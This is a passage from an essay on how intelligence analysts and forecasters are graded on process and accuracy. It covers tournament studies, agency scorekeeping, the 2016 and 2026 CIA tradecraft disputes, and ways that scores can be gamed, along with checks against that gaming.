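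The predictions are better evidence for such a checklist, because the researchers made them before scoring the full set of rationales. Their success suggests that people who know the research can list good and bad habits beforehand. But some of that research, including the 2022 study of comparison classes, used forecasts from the same tournament. A stricter test would give every pattern an equal weight in the predicted direction and measure how much of the correlation remains.

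The other limit is that nobody was trying to score well on the sixty patterns themselves, although some forecasters in the last season knew that judges would grade their use of CHAMPS KNOW, which overlaps with several patterns. Once analysts know that mentioning the deadline earns points, they can mention it without thinking about it. Chang and colleagues found that rewarding good practice did not produce the most accurate forecasts, which is a reason to expect the correlations to weaken when analysts are graded on the patterns.

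### Teaching people to reason better

If good reasoning causes accuracy, teaching it should improve forecasts. The IARPA tournament's organizers randomly assigned some newcomers to a course on probability, which covered comparison classes, averaging estimates and common biases. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who took it with 199 who had no training. The two groups were almost equally accurate, although the trained group wrote longer rationales, with more statistical reasoning and more facts even after the researchers allowed for length.

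Because its sample was small, the study could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so its result doesn't contradict the gain of 0.09 that Karvetski and colleagues attributed to training in the larger 2022 analysis. But the course had a much clearer effect on how people wrote than on how well they forecast. An agency that judged its training by its analysts' process marks could easily overestimate how well the training worked.

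The evidence on structured analytic techniques is less encouraging. The best-known technique is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the plausible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. New barriers at Kessel fit both a closure and road repairs, so they should count for little. An order telling customs staff to turn trucks back fits a closure much better than it fits road repairs.

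In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on intelligence analysts. One group used ACH, which they had just learned, while colleagues from the same cohort used no particular method. Both groups estimated probabilities in a problem whose right answers the researchers could calculate. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its estimates were slightly less accurate.

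Karvetski and Mandel (2020) then tested ACH on less tidy evidence in *Coherence of Probability Judgments from Uncertain Evidence*, giving 227 people six cases in which the sources varied in reliability. People who used ACH were no better than the others at giving mutually consistent probabilities. These experiments and Coulthart's review of structured techniques make it hard to justify giving an analyst a higher mark just for using ACH.

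The two experiments don't show that ACH is useless. The researchers supplied both the explanations and the evidence, so the experiments couldn't test whether ACH helps where it might matter most, by prompting an analyst to think of an explanation such as road repairs or to look for a missing document. A completed table may also help a supervisor follow the argument.

Mandel and his coauthors improved accuracy much more by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61% without requiring the analysts to change how they reasoned.

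## The accuracy records of intelligence agencies

Most of the forecasters in these studies were volunteers answering questions that researchers had written to be scored. Intelligence analysts write for officials, who seldom ask questions that precise. Even so, agencies have checked their old reports several times to see how often their judgments were right.

### Early attempts to keep score

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces assessments for the government, reviewed 36 of its own papers on Communist intentions since January 1947. According to Riehle, the reviewers classed 25 as "proved correct", 8 as "not yet proved incorrect" and 3 as incorrect. All three errors concerned China, where Britain intercepted few communications and knew little about how the leaders thought.

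The committee was right in 69% of the 36 papers, or in 89% of the 28 that events had settled. Neither figure includes its worst failures, which were missing the Berlin blockade of 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, because the review covered only written assessments and the committee had written no warning of either. The reviewers also admitted that they had drafted some judgments "somewhat equivocally". In March 1950, for example, the committee thought a war with the Soviet Union unlikely before 1952 but gave no end date. Riehle notes that this assessment could therefore have applied to the rest of the Cold War.

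The American agencies tried something similar from 1955 to 1962. The Office of National Estimates, the CIA office that drafted the agencies' joint forecasts, led nearly 150 "validity studies". Reviewers usually waited six months to a year, then decided whether the judgments in an estimate had held up, had proved wrong or were still impossible to check. In most studies they found that the main conclusions had held up. They gave no percentages, and no common criteria for their verdicts are known.

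Some of the verdicts were unfair because the estimates contained so few numbers. In 1956 analysts saw a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement in Algeria within a year. No settlement came, and the reviewers called the judgment incorrect. But if the analysts meant 55%, they gave a 45% chance of no settlement. Their Brier score for that one event would have been about 0.30, only slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50%.

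Officials often asked the office for its "batting average", the share of attempts in which a baseball player gets a hit. Abbot Smith, the office's deputy director, tried to calculate one, decided it was impossible, and explained why in a 1969 article. The estimates contained about 25,000 judgments, many of them conditional, placed in subordinate clauses or qualified with words like "probably". Often nobody learned what had happened. American policy also changed some of the outcomes. A 1955 estimate suggested that Brazil would move to the left, and reviewers thought US economic aid was part of the reason it had not. Many of the judgments were also so easy that Smith compared a high average to a professional team's record against amateurs.

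The programme petered out in about 1962. In the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political forecasts for a year, then stopped because half of the predicted events never resolved either way.

The validity studies still taught the agencies something. In 1958, Smith reviewed eight years of estimates on the Soviet Union and noticed that the most important mistakes came from a reluctance to believe that the Soviet bloc would change. Analysts had not even hinted at the 1956 uprisings in Eastern Europe. Such patterns are easy to find in hindsight, though. With numerical forecasts, Smith could have checked whether analysts generally gave change too low a probability or had only missed a few famous cases.

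### Inferring probabilities from vague wording

Paul Lehner, a researcher at the non-profit organization MITRE, developed a way to score forecasts that contain no numbers. Researchers turn a passage of a report into a question with a definite answer. Several people read the report and write down the probability they think it implies, regardless of their own views. The average of their answers serves as the report's forecast, unless the answers differ so much that the report didn't really make one.

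Suppose a report called the closure of the Kessel crossing "a growing possibility". If three readers took this to mean a probability of 50%, 55% and 60%, the researchers could use the average, 55%, as the forecast. Readers who took it to mean 15%, 55% and 95% would produce the same average, but an official reading the report would have learned very little.

*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* first tested the method on ten unclassified products, including the declassified main judgments of two national estimates. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated.

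In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Lehner applied the method to 41 classified reports, each the joint work of analysts from several American agencies. They wrote 99 questions based on the reports and posted them on the intelligence community's internal prediction market, where analysts buy and sell shares in possible events using points and the price serves as a probability. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then gave up to four probabilities for each question:

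- their own forecast before reading the report
- the forecast that the report implied
- what the report implied in light of later news
- their own forecast after reading it

The market was more accurate than the reports. Its probabilities were 0.30 away from the truth on average, while those that readers inferred from the reports were 0.42 away. The reports also seemed to exaggerate how likely events were. Of 22 events that readers thought the reports put at around 50%, only two happened.

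The readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, the probabilities they inferred differed by at least 50 percentage points. These were polished reports on important subjects, so this is strong evidence that officials can be unsure what even a carefully worded report means.

### Mandel's objections and the reply

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, doubted that the comparison was fair. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), he argued that readers could not put aside a personal forecast they had just written down. The readers' own forecasts had a correlation of 0.52 with the ones they inferred. Mandel also recalculated the results as Brier scores.

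| Source of the probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| Inferred from the report | 0.252 |
| Inferred from the report and later news | 0.238 |

Stastny and Lehner had suggested that the market did well because it combined many opinions, but the analysts who read the reports made individual forecasts that were about as accurate as the market's. Mandel lists other possible reasons for the market's advantage over the reports: its users choose which questions to answer, update their forecasts whenever they like and find out how accurate they were.

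Mandel also reports that the readers' forecasts after reading scored 0.150, better than the market's. This figure looks like a mistake. He gives its standard deviation as 0.355, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average can vary that much only if nearly all of them are exactly 0 or 1. Forecasts given as probabilities are unlikely to produce such scores. Stastny and Lehner found a much smaller benefit from reading, with readers becoming more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91.

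In their reply, Stastny and Lehner pointed out that any two sensible forecasts of the same events will be correlated. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies an official forecast will produce two similar lists, because both are higher in summer. A better test is to compare one reader's inferred probabilities with another reader's own forecasts, since the second reader's opinions can't have influenced the first reader's inferences. That correlation averaged 0.26, compared with 0.43 when both sets came from the same reader. The difference between the squares of these correlations suggests that personal opinion explains about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

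This answers Mandel's point about the correlation fairly well, although an estimate based on five readers is rough. Stastny and Lehner also denied that a report contains a true probability for readers to find. They had measured the accuracy of reports as readers understood them, which is also how officials receive them. But this measure can't separate poor judgment from poor wording, and Stastny and Lehner don't explain in their reply why individual readers did as well as the market.

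### The Canadian record

In a study published in 2014, Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. These forecasts were better material because the analysts had given numerical probabilities, so nobody had to infer them. Two experts from outside the secretariat judged what had happened.

The analysts did very well. Riehle gives their error rates as 5% for false negatives (events they wrongly expected not to happen) and 7% for false positives. Their forecasts were also much better calibrated than those in the American study. The calibration index is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events occurred, so 0 is perfect. It was 0.016 for the Canadian forecasts, 0.047 for the American prediction market, and 0.097 for the probabilities that readers inferred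 from the 41 reports.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Suppose an analyst gives a large set of events an 80% chance and 95% of them happen. Her average single-event Brier score is 0.07, but it would have improved to 0.0475 if she had said 95%. She can tell which events will happen but gives them probabilities that are too low. Once an agency knew her record, it could correct for this by moving her probabilities further from 50%, without retraining anyone.

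Mandel notes that the Canadian analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more to policy, and suggests that pressure to answer for mistakes may be the reason. His team kept tracking the Canadian forecasts and published further studies in 2018 and 2021. In *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, he and Tetlock point to underconfidence in strategic forecasts and in experiments with analysts. They worry that agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence without first checking whether they are overconfident. If analysts are already too cautious, such training will make their reports less informative.

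In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the Canadian study but doubted that its results would apply elsewhere. Nearly all the forecasts covered less than a year, and 59% covered less than six months. More than half had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were almost certain and right. The best teams in the IARPA tournament achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods, but the two groups had no questions in common, so nobody can say which was more accurate.

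Accuracy scores depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with weather forecasting, which is easier in Phoenix, where the weather seldom changes, than in St. Louis, where it often does. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about the particular case. If it happens half the time, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

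Experts had rated 55% of the Canadian questions as harder, but they did so after the events, when outcomes tend to look more obvious than they were. Another result suggests that many of the questions were easy. According to *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, a paper on technology predictions, the intelligence forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes. If half the events had a true chance of 70% and the rest 30%, even perfect probabilities would explain only 16%. The Canadian analysts could reach 76% only because most of the events were close to certain to happen or close to certain not to. The analysts still deserve credit for knowing which, but the result is weak evidence of how well they would forecast events with nearly even odds.

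### The review of naval intelligence

American agencies have published much less. ODNI reviewed the Office of Naval Intelligence's work for fiscal year 2015 and later released records of the review under the Freedom of Information Act. According to Riehle's summary, about 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate", while about 56% of the naval office's products met that standard. He adds that 45% of all judgments were "unclear".

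Riehle's percentages for the naval office and its peers have different bases. He describes the first as a share of judgments and the second as a share of products, and a product usually contains several judgments. If a product passes only when all its judgments prove accurate, then a product with four independent judgments, each with an 87% chance of being right, would pass 57% of the time. The naval analysts could therefore have been as accurate as their peers, even though their office's record looks much worse.

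The 45% figure for unclear judgments is also ambiguous. If it covers the same judgments as the 87% success rate, graders must have excluded the unclear ones before calculating that rate, because the two figures add up to more than 100%. Events would then have confirmed only about 48% of all judgments (87% of the remaining 55%). If the 45% refers to the naval products instead, vague wording could account for most of their shortfall. The safest conclusion is that vague forecasts were common in official reports eight years after ODNI issued its standards.

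### Comparing tradecraft and accuracy in the same reports

ODNI seems to have the data to test whether better tradecraft goes with more accurate forecasts, because its graders graded these products on tradecraft and also checked their accuracy. Riehle says they assessed accuracy separately from the other standards. No agency appears to have published a correlation between tradecraft and accuracy.

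The studies that Immerman mentioned may be such a comparison. He was in a good position to know, since he ran ODNI's analytic standards office from 2007 to 2009. But no public source shows how many reports were graded, who graded them or how strong the relationship was. If the graders knew the outcomes, outcome bias could have produced the same result.

The closest published test uses 105 course reports by Dutch military trainees, who wrote about real security issues using open sources. Manger and van der Weide marked the tradecraft of each report and scored its forecast. To score the forecasts, they converted verbal probabilities into numbers, using the midpoints of the Dutch forces' official ranges, and searched a news archive to see what had happened.

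The forecasts were not very accurate. Their average single-event Brier score was 0.185, only a little better than the 0.21 that someone would have scored by giving every event a 30% chance, the rate at which the events occurred. The trainees were much better at recognizing what wouldn't happen than what would. Only about 6% of the events they considered unlikely took place, but about 44% of those they considered likely did not.

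Reports with higher tradecraft marks tended to have better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.36. The link was clearer when Manger and van der Weide set aside about 25 reports with a 50% forecast and checked only whether the others were on the right side of 50%. A randomly chosen report on the right side had a higher mark than a randomly chosen one on the wrong side about three-quarters of the time. The 50% reports had lower marks than those on the right side, and the events they forecast happened only 28% of the time. Many of the trainees who wrote them had probably chosen 50% because they hadn't worked out an answer.

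Manger and van der Weide found no clear link between Brier scores and the marks for sourcing, distinguishing fact from judgment, considering alternatives, or relevance. The marks for logic and for explaining uncertainty were more clearly linked to Brier scores. The IARPA tournament had similar results. Oversimplified arguments went with poor forecasts, but discussing alternative scenarios added nothing to the composite score.

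The correlation of 0.36 is surprisingly high for single forecasts, which depend heavily on luck. Karvetski and colleagues' composite reached only 0.19, even though they had chosen its weights to predict accuracy. Part of the difference may be chance, since the Dutch study was small. Outcome bias is another possible cause. The researchers used only reports whose deadlines had passed, so they may have known some of the outcomes when they marked the tradecraft. The study is encouraging for the tradecraft standards, but an agency could run a much better test by marking its reports on the day it issues them and scoring the forecasts later.

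### The dispute over whether to keep score

In 2014 Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and Richard Zeckhauser, an economist, argued that scoring intelligence estimates is possible and desirable, and that agencies could do it without changing how analysts work. People tend to judge agencies by a few notorious failures. Friedman and Zeckhauser pointed out that without a systematic record, nobody can tell whether those failures are typical.

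Several of Smith's objections have practical answers. An agency could check a random sample of 400 judgments instead of 25,000 and estimate its success rate to within about five percentage points. Vague wording is a problem, but the Canadian researchers could judge about 80% of the forecasts they examined, and Lehner's method can show which of the rest mean anything to a reader. Agencies can account for easy questions by comparing analysts with other people who answered the same ones, or by asking outsiders to rate the difficulty in advance. Tetlock and Mellers prefer ratings in advance but warn that they are hard to make because raters have to predict how unpredictable something will be.

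Missing evidence is harder to deal with. Friedman and Zeckhauser also count judgments about the present as estimates, such as the American agencies' conclusion in 2007 that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme. The truth about a secret programme may not come out for decades. Riehle distinguishes questions about physical facts, such as a missile's range, from questions about what a leader will decide. An agency that scores only the judgments it can check may end up scoring only its easiest ones.

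Accuracy records can also mislead because a useful warning may look like a false alarm. Riehle reports that an Estonian commander, General Martin Herem, told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job, since an enemy might call off an attack once Estonia mobilized. An agency could list such cases separately, but analysts would be tempted to claim that every false alarm had prevented the event it warned of.

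Brier scores also treat a missed war and a false alarm as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only error was missing World War III should not expect public praise. An agency could give more weight to important questions, as long as it chose the weights before it knew the answers.

Agencies have other reasons for keeping their scores secret. Manger and van der Weide note that published results could show adversaries what an agency can predict and which subjects it follows, and could embarrass it if the public expected better. An agency could still keep scores for its own use. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, said in 2016 that the CIA tracks how well its judgments hold up, and that the numbers looked like baseball fielding percentages, which are usually above 95%, rather than batting averages. Without the questions and the scoring rules, outsiders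 can't tell how much of the reported success comes from skill rather than from easy or vague forecasts.

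## How analysts and forecasters game each grade

Analysts game a grade when they raise it without improving the work behind it, and they can do this without being dishonest. The high success rate that Michael Morell described at the CIA could come from skill, or from forecasts so vague and easy that they rarely failed. Analysts can inflate a process grade too. An analyst who sincerely thinks that good reports have maps will add one, even if it doesn't improve the analysis.

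### Raising a process mark without better analysis

The Kessel report scored 16 of 24 points for tradecraft, and its author could probably raise that to 21 in half an hour. Adding a map from the office files would raise her mark for visuals from 0 to 2. A paragraph on two alternatives she doesn't intend to investigate might raise her mark for alternatives from 1 to 2. A sentence on what would change the odds and another on why her view has shifted since January could earn a point each. These additions would leave her forecast at 75%, so its Brier score would stay the same.

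Some of these additions help the reader, since a minister may not know where Kessel is, so a grader can't treat every addition as a trick. The grader needs to know whether the writer did the thinking behind the sentence, but often can't tell from the page.

Caveats are just as easy to write. "We cannot rule out a change in Arvenia's position" would be true of any country. Stock caveats like this also give the writer an excuse if she is wrong. A useful caveat names a fact and its effect, such as "if the order to customs staff is only a drill, the chance of closure falls to about 30%".

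An analyst can also apply a structured technique after she has made up her mind. Suppose she has settled on closure and fills in an ACH table to go with the report. The order to customs staff counts against road repairs, and a contractor's invoice for asphalt counts against closure, so an honest table has one item against each. But she lists the order three times: as the intercept, the informant's account, and a newspaper story based on the informant. She leaves out the invoice as unconfirmed. The table then has three items against road repairs and none against closure, and a grader who sees only the table will find nothing wrong with it. If she had to record her probability before and after the exercise, a supervisor could at least see whether the technique ever changed her mind.

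There is little evidence of how often working analysts do any of this, and the best of it comes from graders. The fifteen graders in the SWARM project's study marked 64 reports, then took part in a focus group and a survey. According to van Gelder, one theme was that the scale seemed to encourage "box-ticking", in which a grader looks for surface signs that a report meets a standard. For example, a grader marking how well a report separates information from assumptions has to work out what the assumptions are, which is hard. A tired grader may just look for statements labelled as assumptions and give more points for more labels. An analyst who knows this can add labels to raise the grade. But the graders were describing their own temptation, and the study did not find any analyst exploiting it.

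Critics of the standards mostly offer warnings rather than examples. In an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a writer who wants to modernize the standards rather than scrap them warns that tradecraft could become "performative". The writer complains that ODNI lists relevance to the reader only fifth of nine standards, while the rules for formatting endnotes are nearly as detailed as a publisher's style manual. Peter Mattis, a specialist on Chinese intelligence, argues in War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* that effort spent on tradecraft brings little once analysts meet a few basic standards, because credibility depends more on expertise. His objection is closer to the multitask problem than to gaming, since an analyst could follow every standard in good faith and still have been better off spending the time learning Arvenian.

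According to The Intercept (2024), former CIA analyst John Gentry described "politicization by omission" in the Obama years, when analysis left out issues that might displease superiors. Graders of finished reports can't see this tactic. The same article cites a 2015 survey at US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, in which over 65% of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis. Respondents could cite editorial disagreement and conflict with earlier judgments as well as politics, so the figure doesn't measure political pressure alone, but it suggests that a report can change a lot before a grader reads it.

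Defenders reply that critics confuse the standards with the way some offices enforce them. James Kwoun, an Army officer at the Defense Intelligence Agency, makes this case in *The Limits of Intuition*, published in War on the Rocks. His agency applies the standards even to one-paragraph notes and relaxes its enforcement during crises. Under ODNI's guide, graders should likewise allow for a report's length, purpose and deadline, so they don't have to reward padding. Kwoun also suggests a quick check through an imagined example, in which a battalion commander asks an intelligence officer how he reached his conclusion. An officer who has only listed the alternatives, without weighing them, will struggle to answer.

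Even a token alternative has some value. A reader can object if the analyst dismisses road repairs in two sentences, but objecting is harder if the report never mentions road repairs.

### The 2016 assessment of Russian election interference

One unusually well-documented case shows how signs of rigour can accompany a weak argument. In a joint assessment dated 30 December 2016, American intelligence agencies judged that Russia had tried to undermine faith in the presidential election and denigrate Hillary Clinton, and that President Vladimir Putin "aspired" to help Donald Trump win. McLaughlin (2025) reported for NPR, in *CIA reviews report on Russian interference in the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, that John Ratcliffe, Trump's CIA director, asked the agency's analysts in May 2025 to re-examine how the assessment was produced.

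The reviewers published their findings as the CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025). They criticized the "aspired" judgment on several grounds:

- The CIA and the FBI gave it "high confidence", which the assessment's own annex reserved for judgments with several good sources. It relied mainly on one highly classified report. The National Security Agency (NSA) chose "moderate confidence", which the reviewers thought fitted ICD 203 better.
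- The authors explored no alternatives and left out credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.
- The main text referred readers to a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The agencies' leaders included the summary over the objections of the authors and senior CIA managers.

The authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to agree on the draft with other agencies. The reviewers thought this haste had probably led editors to focus on precise wording and sourcing instead of larger changes to the argument.

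But the reviewers also called the overall assessment defensible and much of its tradecraft robust. They praised its use of 173 intelligence reports and 74 citations of public sources, and considered it more rigorous than most such assessments. A grader who counted sources would have been impressed by all 247, though the disputed judgment rested mainly on one. The reference to the dossier made that judgment look better supported but, in the reviewers' opinion, weakened it. This is a documented case of a judgment looking stronger than it was, but the review contains no evidence that anyone was deliberately trying to earn tradecraft marks.

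Supporters see the review as overdue. In its announcement, the CIA (2025) stressed that career professionals had carried it out and quoted Ratcliffe's charge that agency heads had created a "politically charged environment". The Washington Times (2025) reported his promise to help end the "weaponization" of intelligence. The supporters' strongest evidence is that many of the objections date from December 2016, so they don't depend on hindsight. The NSA's director wrote that his analysts were not fully comfortable with the time they had. The two heads of the CIA's Russia centre asked John Brennan, then the agency's director, to remove the "aspired" judgment. One business day before analysts met to debate the draft, Brennan had told CIA staff that agency heads agreed on Russia's intent.

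Critics object less to the findings than to how Ratcliffe used them. He wrote on X that officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals", and The Japan Times notes that he didn't mention the reviewers' support for the original conclusion. That support appears near the bottom of page seven of eight. DiResta (2025), in *Retconning ‘Russiagate’*, accuses him of encouraging people to rewrite history. The officers who drafted the assessment consistently told the reviewers they had not felt pressured to reach particular conclusions.

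The review provides good evidence that leaders interfered with the process and overstated their confidence in one judgment, but much less evidence that they manipulated the intelligence. No event will settle what Putin privately wanted, so there is no outcome grade to compare with the process grade. That gives officials a lot of freedom to choose which half of a mixed review to quote.

The timing of a review also matters. The CIA routinely reviews its work on controversial subjects, but it skipped this assessment in 2017. Officers told the reviewers that the assessment was too politically sensitive to examine then. Different leaders later ordered a review that suited the president.

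### The retractions of 2026

On 20 February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe had ordered 19 reports from the previous decade retracted or substantially revised. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, had picked them from the hundreds it read. A second review, under the CIA's deputy director, agreed that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not politically independent.

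The CIA released redacted copies of three of the retracted reports, on women in violent white extremist movements (2021), pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa (2015), and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic (2020). They came from the Biden, Obama and first Trump administrations respectively, as Lyngaas notes in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*. Officials have not named the others, according to The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026).

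Ratcliffe said the agency has a responsibility to correct the record when rigour slips. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed and said he had been sending such reports back for years because they "contain no intelligence". The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026) says the 2015 report advocated new LGBT academic programmes at universities in the region. If that description is fair, the report broke a rule both parties accept, ICD 203's ban on analysts shaping their work to promote a policy.

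Brian O'Neill, a retired CIA executive who used to review items for the president's daily briefing, read the same three reports and disagreed. He writes in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* that the reports contain clear judgments, cite their reporting and draw implications without recommending a policy. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, accused the administration of letting politics override professional judgment.

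*Pulling Reports, Playing Politics* (Stabile, 2026) defends the 2021 report on extremism. The report discussed supporters of two groups that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named, and it described women taking up new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a court sentenced Dallas Humber, a woman who produced propaganda for a white supremacist network, to 30 years in prison. Her case is some evidence that the report was accurate, but it is weak evidence about tradecraft, because a badly argued report can still turn out right. Stabile also notes the board's political ties. Its members include Devin Nunes, who as a congressman disputed the agencies' findings on Russian interference.

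These people often mark different things. Cotton complains about relevance, O'Neill looks at argument and sourcing, and Stabile relies partly on what happened later. The CIA's announcement doesn't include marks for each standard, and political independence isn't one of the nine tradecraft standards. An independent panel could mark the three released reports alongside similar ones the agency kept, without knowing which were which. The redactions would make sourcing hard to judge, but the panel could settle whether the 2015 report recommends a policy.

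### How selective grading misleads

Officials can mislead the public with accurate process grades by choosing which reports to grade. Suppose an agency has 150 reports whose conclusions a director likes and 150 whose conclusions he dislikes, and strict graders would fail 10% of each. If he has only the disliked reports graded, he can announce 15 real failures, and the public will conclude that bad tradecraft comes from one political side. To detect this, someone would have to grade the other 150 reports, since the 15 failures were graded correctly.

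ODNI's annual grading avoids this problem because it draws reports at random. The advisory board may have avoided it too, but The Federalist, which took the board's side, acknowledges that it is unclear how the board chose the 300 reports it audited. Until the board publishes its method and the failure rate for different kinds of report, the 19 retractions can't show that the CIA's work leans in any direction or that the board was biased.

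Critics also predict that retractions will change how analysts write. O'Neill expects them to hedge and to avoid subjects that bring punishment. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and the loss of security clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. Shane Harris of *The Atlantic*, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), reported that the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump's return. His figures come from people who described an unpublished, voluntary survey, and the number of respondents is unknown. The figures also measure worry rather than hedging. An agency could measure hedging directly by counting how many judgments on sensitive subjects gave probabilities near 50% before and after February 2026.

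### Making a forecasting record look better

Vague wording is the simplest way to game an outcome grade, because a forecast that nobody can score can't hurt the forecaster's average. Kwoun describes two rules that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) uses against it. Analysts must give absolute probabilities ("likely") instead of relative ones ("more likely"), because "closure is now more likely" could describe a rise from 2% to 3% or from 40% to 80%. They must also assess events, actions or behavior instead of mental states. This second rule would have ruled out the 2016 assessment's judgment about what Putin "aspired" to, but the other agencies had excluded the DIA from that assessment. The rule has a drawback, since leaders often want to know what a rival intends.

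Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, just as a weather forecaster could improve her record by moving from St. Louis to Phoenix. Organizers usually correct for this by subtracting a forecaster's score from the crowd's score on the same question. Everyone scores about equally well on easy questions, so answering them adds almost nothing to her result. The score remains proper as long as she can't influence the crowd, because the crowd's score then doesn't affect her best answer. She can still skip questions on which other people know more than she does, so organizers may also need to assign questions.

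But scoring forecasters against the crowd gives them a reason to withhold information. Suppose the crowd puts the Kessel closure at 50% and a forecaster learns something that raises her own estimate to 80%. She now expects to score 0.16 and the crowd to score 0.25, an advantage of 0.09. If she posts what she knows and the crowd moves to 80%, she loses that advantage. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, rationales from the outcome group changed fewer readers' forecasts than those from the process group. Some of the outcome group may have withheld information, or they may just have put less effort into writing for which they got no credit. To discourage withholding, organizers can score teams instead of individuals, or give credit for rationales that improve other people's forecasts.

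Forecasters can also get a good score by waiting. In many tournaments, a person's score on a question is an average over the days since their first forecast. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, there is no useful evidence for the first 50, and the event eventually happens. Someone who says 50% at the start and 90% from day 51 averages 0.13. Someone who says nothing until day 51 and then says 90% averages 0.01.

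Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) discuss two fixes in *Individual foresight*. Some researchers fill in the missing days with the crowd's average forecast. If the crowd also said 50% for the first 50 days, both people in the example score 0.13. But a forecaster who expects to do worse than the crowd early on can still improve her score by skipping those days and being scored on the crowd's forecast instead.

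Schuler and colleagues prefer to give errors more weight as time passes, because forecasters who are still wrong when evidence is plentiful have less excuse. If the weights rise steadily from day 1 to day 100, the last 50 days carry about 75% of the total. Weighting alone doesn't penalize a late start, so a contest also needs a rule for missing days. The researchers tested several scores on four years of tournament data from 9,694 forecasters and recommend the one with steadily rising weights. On that measure, probability training and teamwork may not have helped, although earlier studies using the ordinary Brier score found that they did.

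The best score also depends on what the forecasts are for. An agency that needs time to act on a warning may care most about accuracy in the first weeks, when these weights are smallest.

Finally, a forecaster may be able to influence the event. In match-fixing, for example, a player who has bet on a result helps bring it about. An Arvenian customs official who had forecast a closure could delay a few trucks and argue that the crossing had closed. Requiring the crossing to stay closed for at least 48 hours makes this harder. Organizers can also exclude people with power over the outcome and avoid questions whose outcome one person could easily determine.

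### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

The Brier score rewards honesty when forecasters want the best expected score, but a prize for first place gives them a different goal. Suppose ten people enter a contest with ten independent questions, and each event has a true probability of 70%. Nine of them report what they believe, with three saying 60% on every question, three saying 70% and three saying 80%. The tenth knows that the true probability is 70% and has to decide what to report to have the best chance of winning.

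If a fraction f of the events happen, someone who reports q on every question has an average score of

(q − f)² + f(1 − f)

The last term is the same for everyone, so whoever has the number closest to f wins. The table shows her chances if the organizer breaks ties at random.

| Her report on every question | Expected Brier score | When she has the best score | Chance of first prize |
|---|---|---|---|
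| 70% | 0.21 | Exactly seven events happen (four-way tie) | 6.7% |
| 80% | 0.22 | Eight or more happen (four-way tie) | 9.6% |
| 85% | 0.2325 | Nine or ten happen (alone) | 14.9% |

Reporting 85% more than doubles her chance of winning, though it worsens her expected score. She also comes last whenever seven or fewer events happen, which is 62% of the time, but last place is no worse for her than second. Honesty works poorly here because it puts her in the middle of the field, where she shares any win with three others. If she knew exactly what her rivals would report, she could get the same chance with 81%, but she doesn't, so she has to go higher.

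A title for the best few forecasters creates a similar temptation. Researchers called the top 2% in the IARPA tournament "superforecasters," and a lucky gambler could have qualified. But the group stayed more accurate than other forecasters for three years in a row, which luck alone would not explain.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues proposed a repair in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2018). The organizer holds a lottery for one point on each question and gives the prize to whoever collects the most points. With n entrants, a person's chance of winning the point is

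1/n + (1/n) × (own accuracy − average accuracy of the others)

where accuracy is 1 minus the Brier score. The chances always add up to 1. An entrant wants the best possible chance of each point, and because the Brier score is proper, she gets it by reporting what she believes. The guarantee depends on her regarding the questions as independent.

In the example, she has a 10.07% chance of each point if she reports honestly and a 9.84% chance if she reports 85%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating. But her honest chance is barely above the average entrant's 10%, so a contest would need a huge number of questions before the best forecaster usually won. The organizer could remove the lottery's luck by dividing the prize money in the same proportions. With $10,000 at stake, she would expect $1,007 if she were honest and $984 if she exaggerated, which is fair but unlikely to attract many entrants.

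### Checks on each tactic

| Tactic | Grade it exploits | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the outward signs of a standard | Process | Question the analyst about the reasoning |
| Adding stock caveats | Process | Ask how each caveat would change the probability |
| Listing token alternatives | Process | Require a probability for each, and signs that it is becoming more likely |
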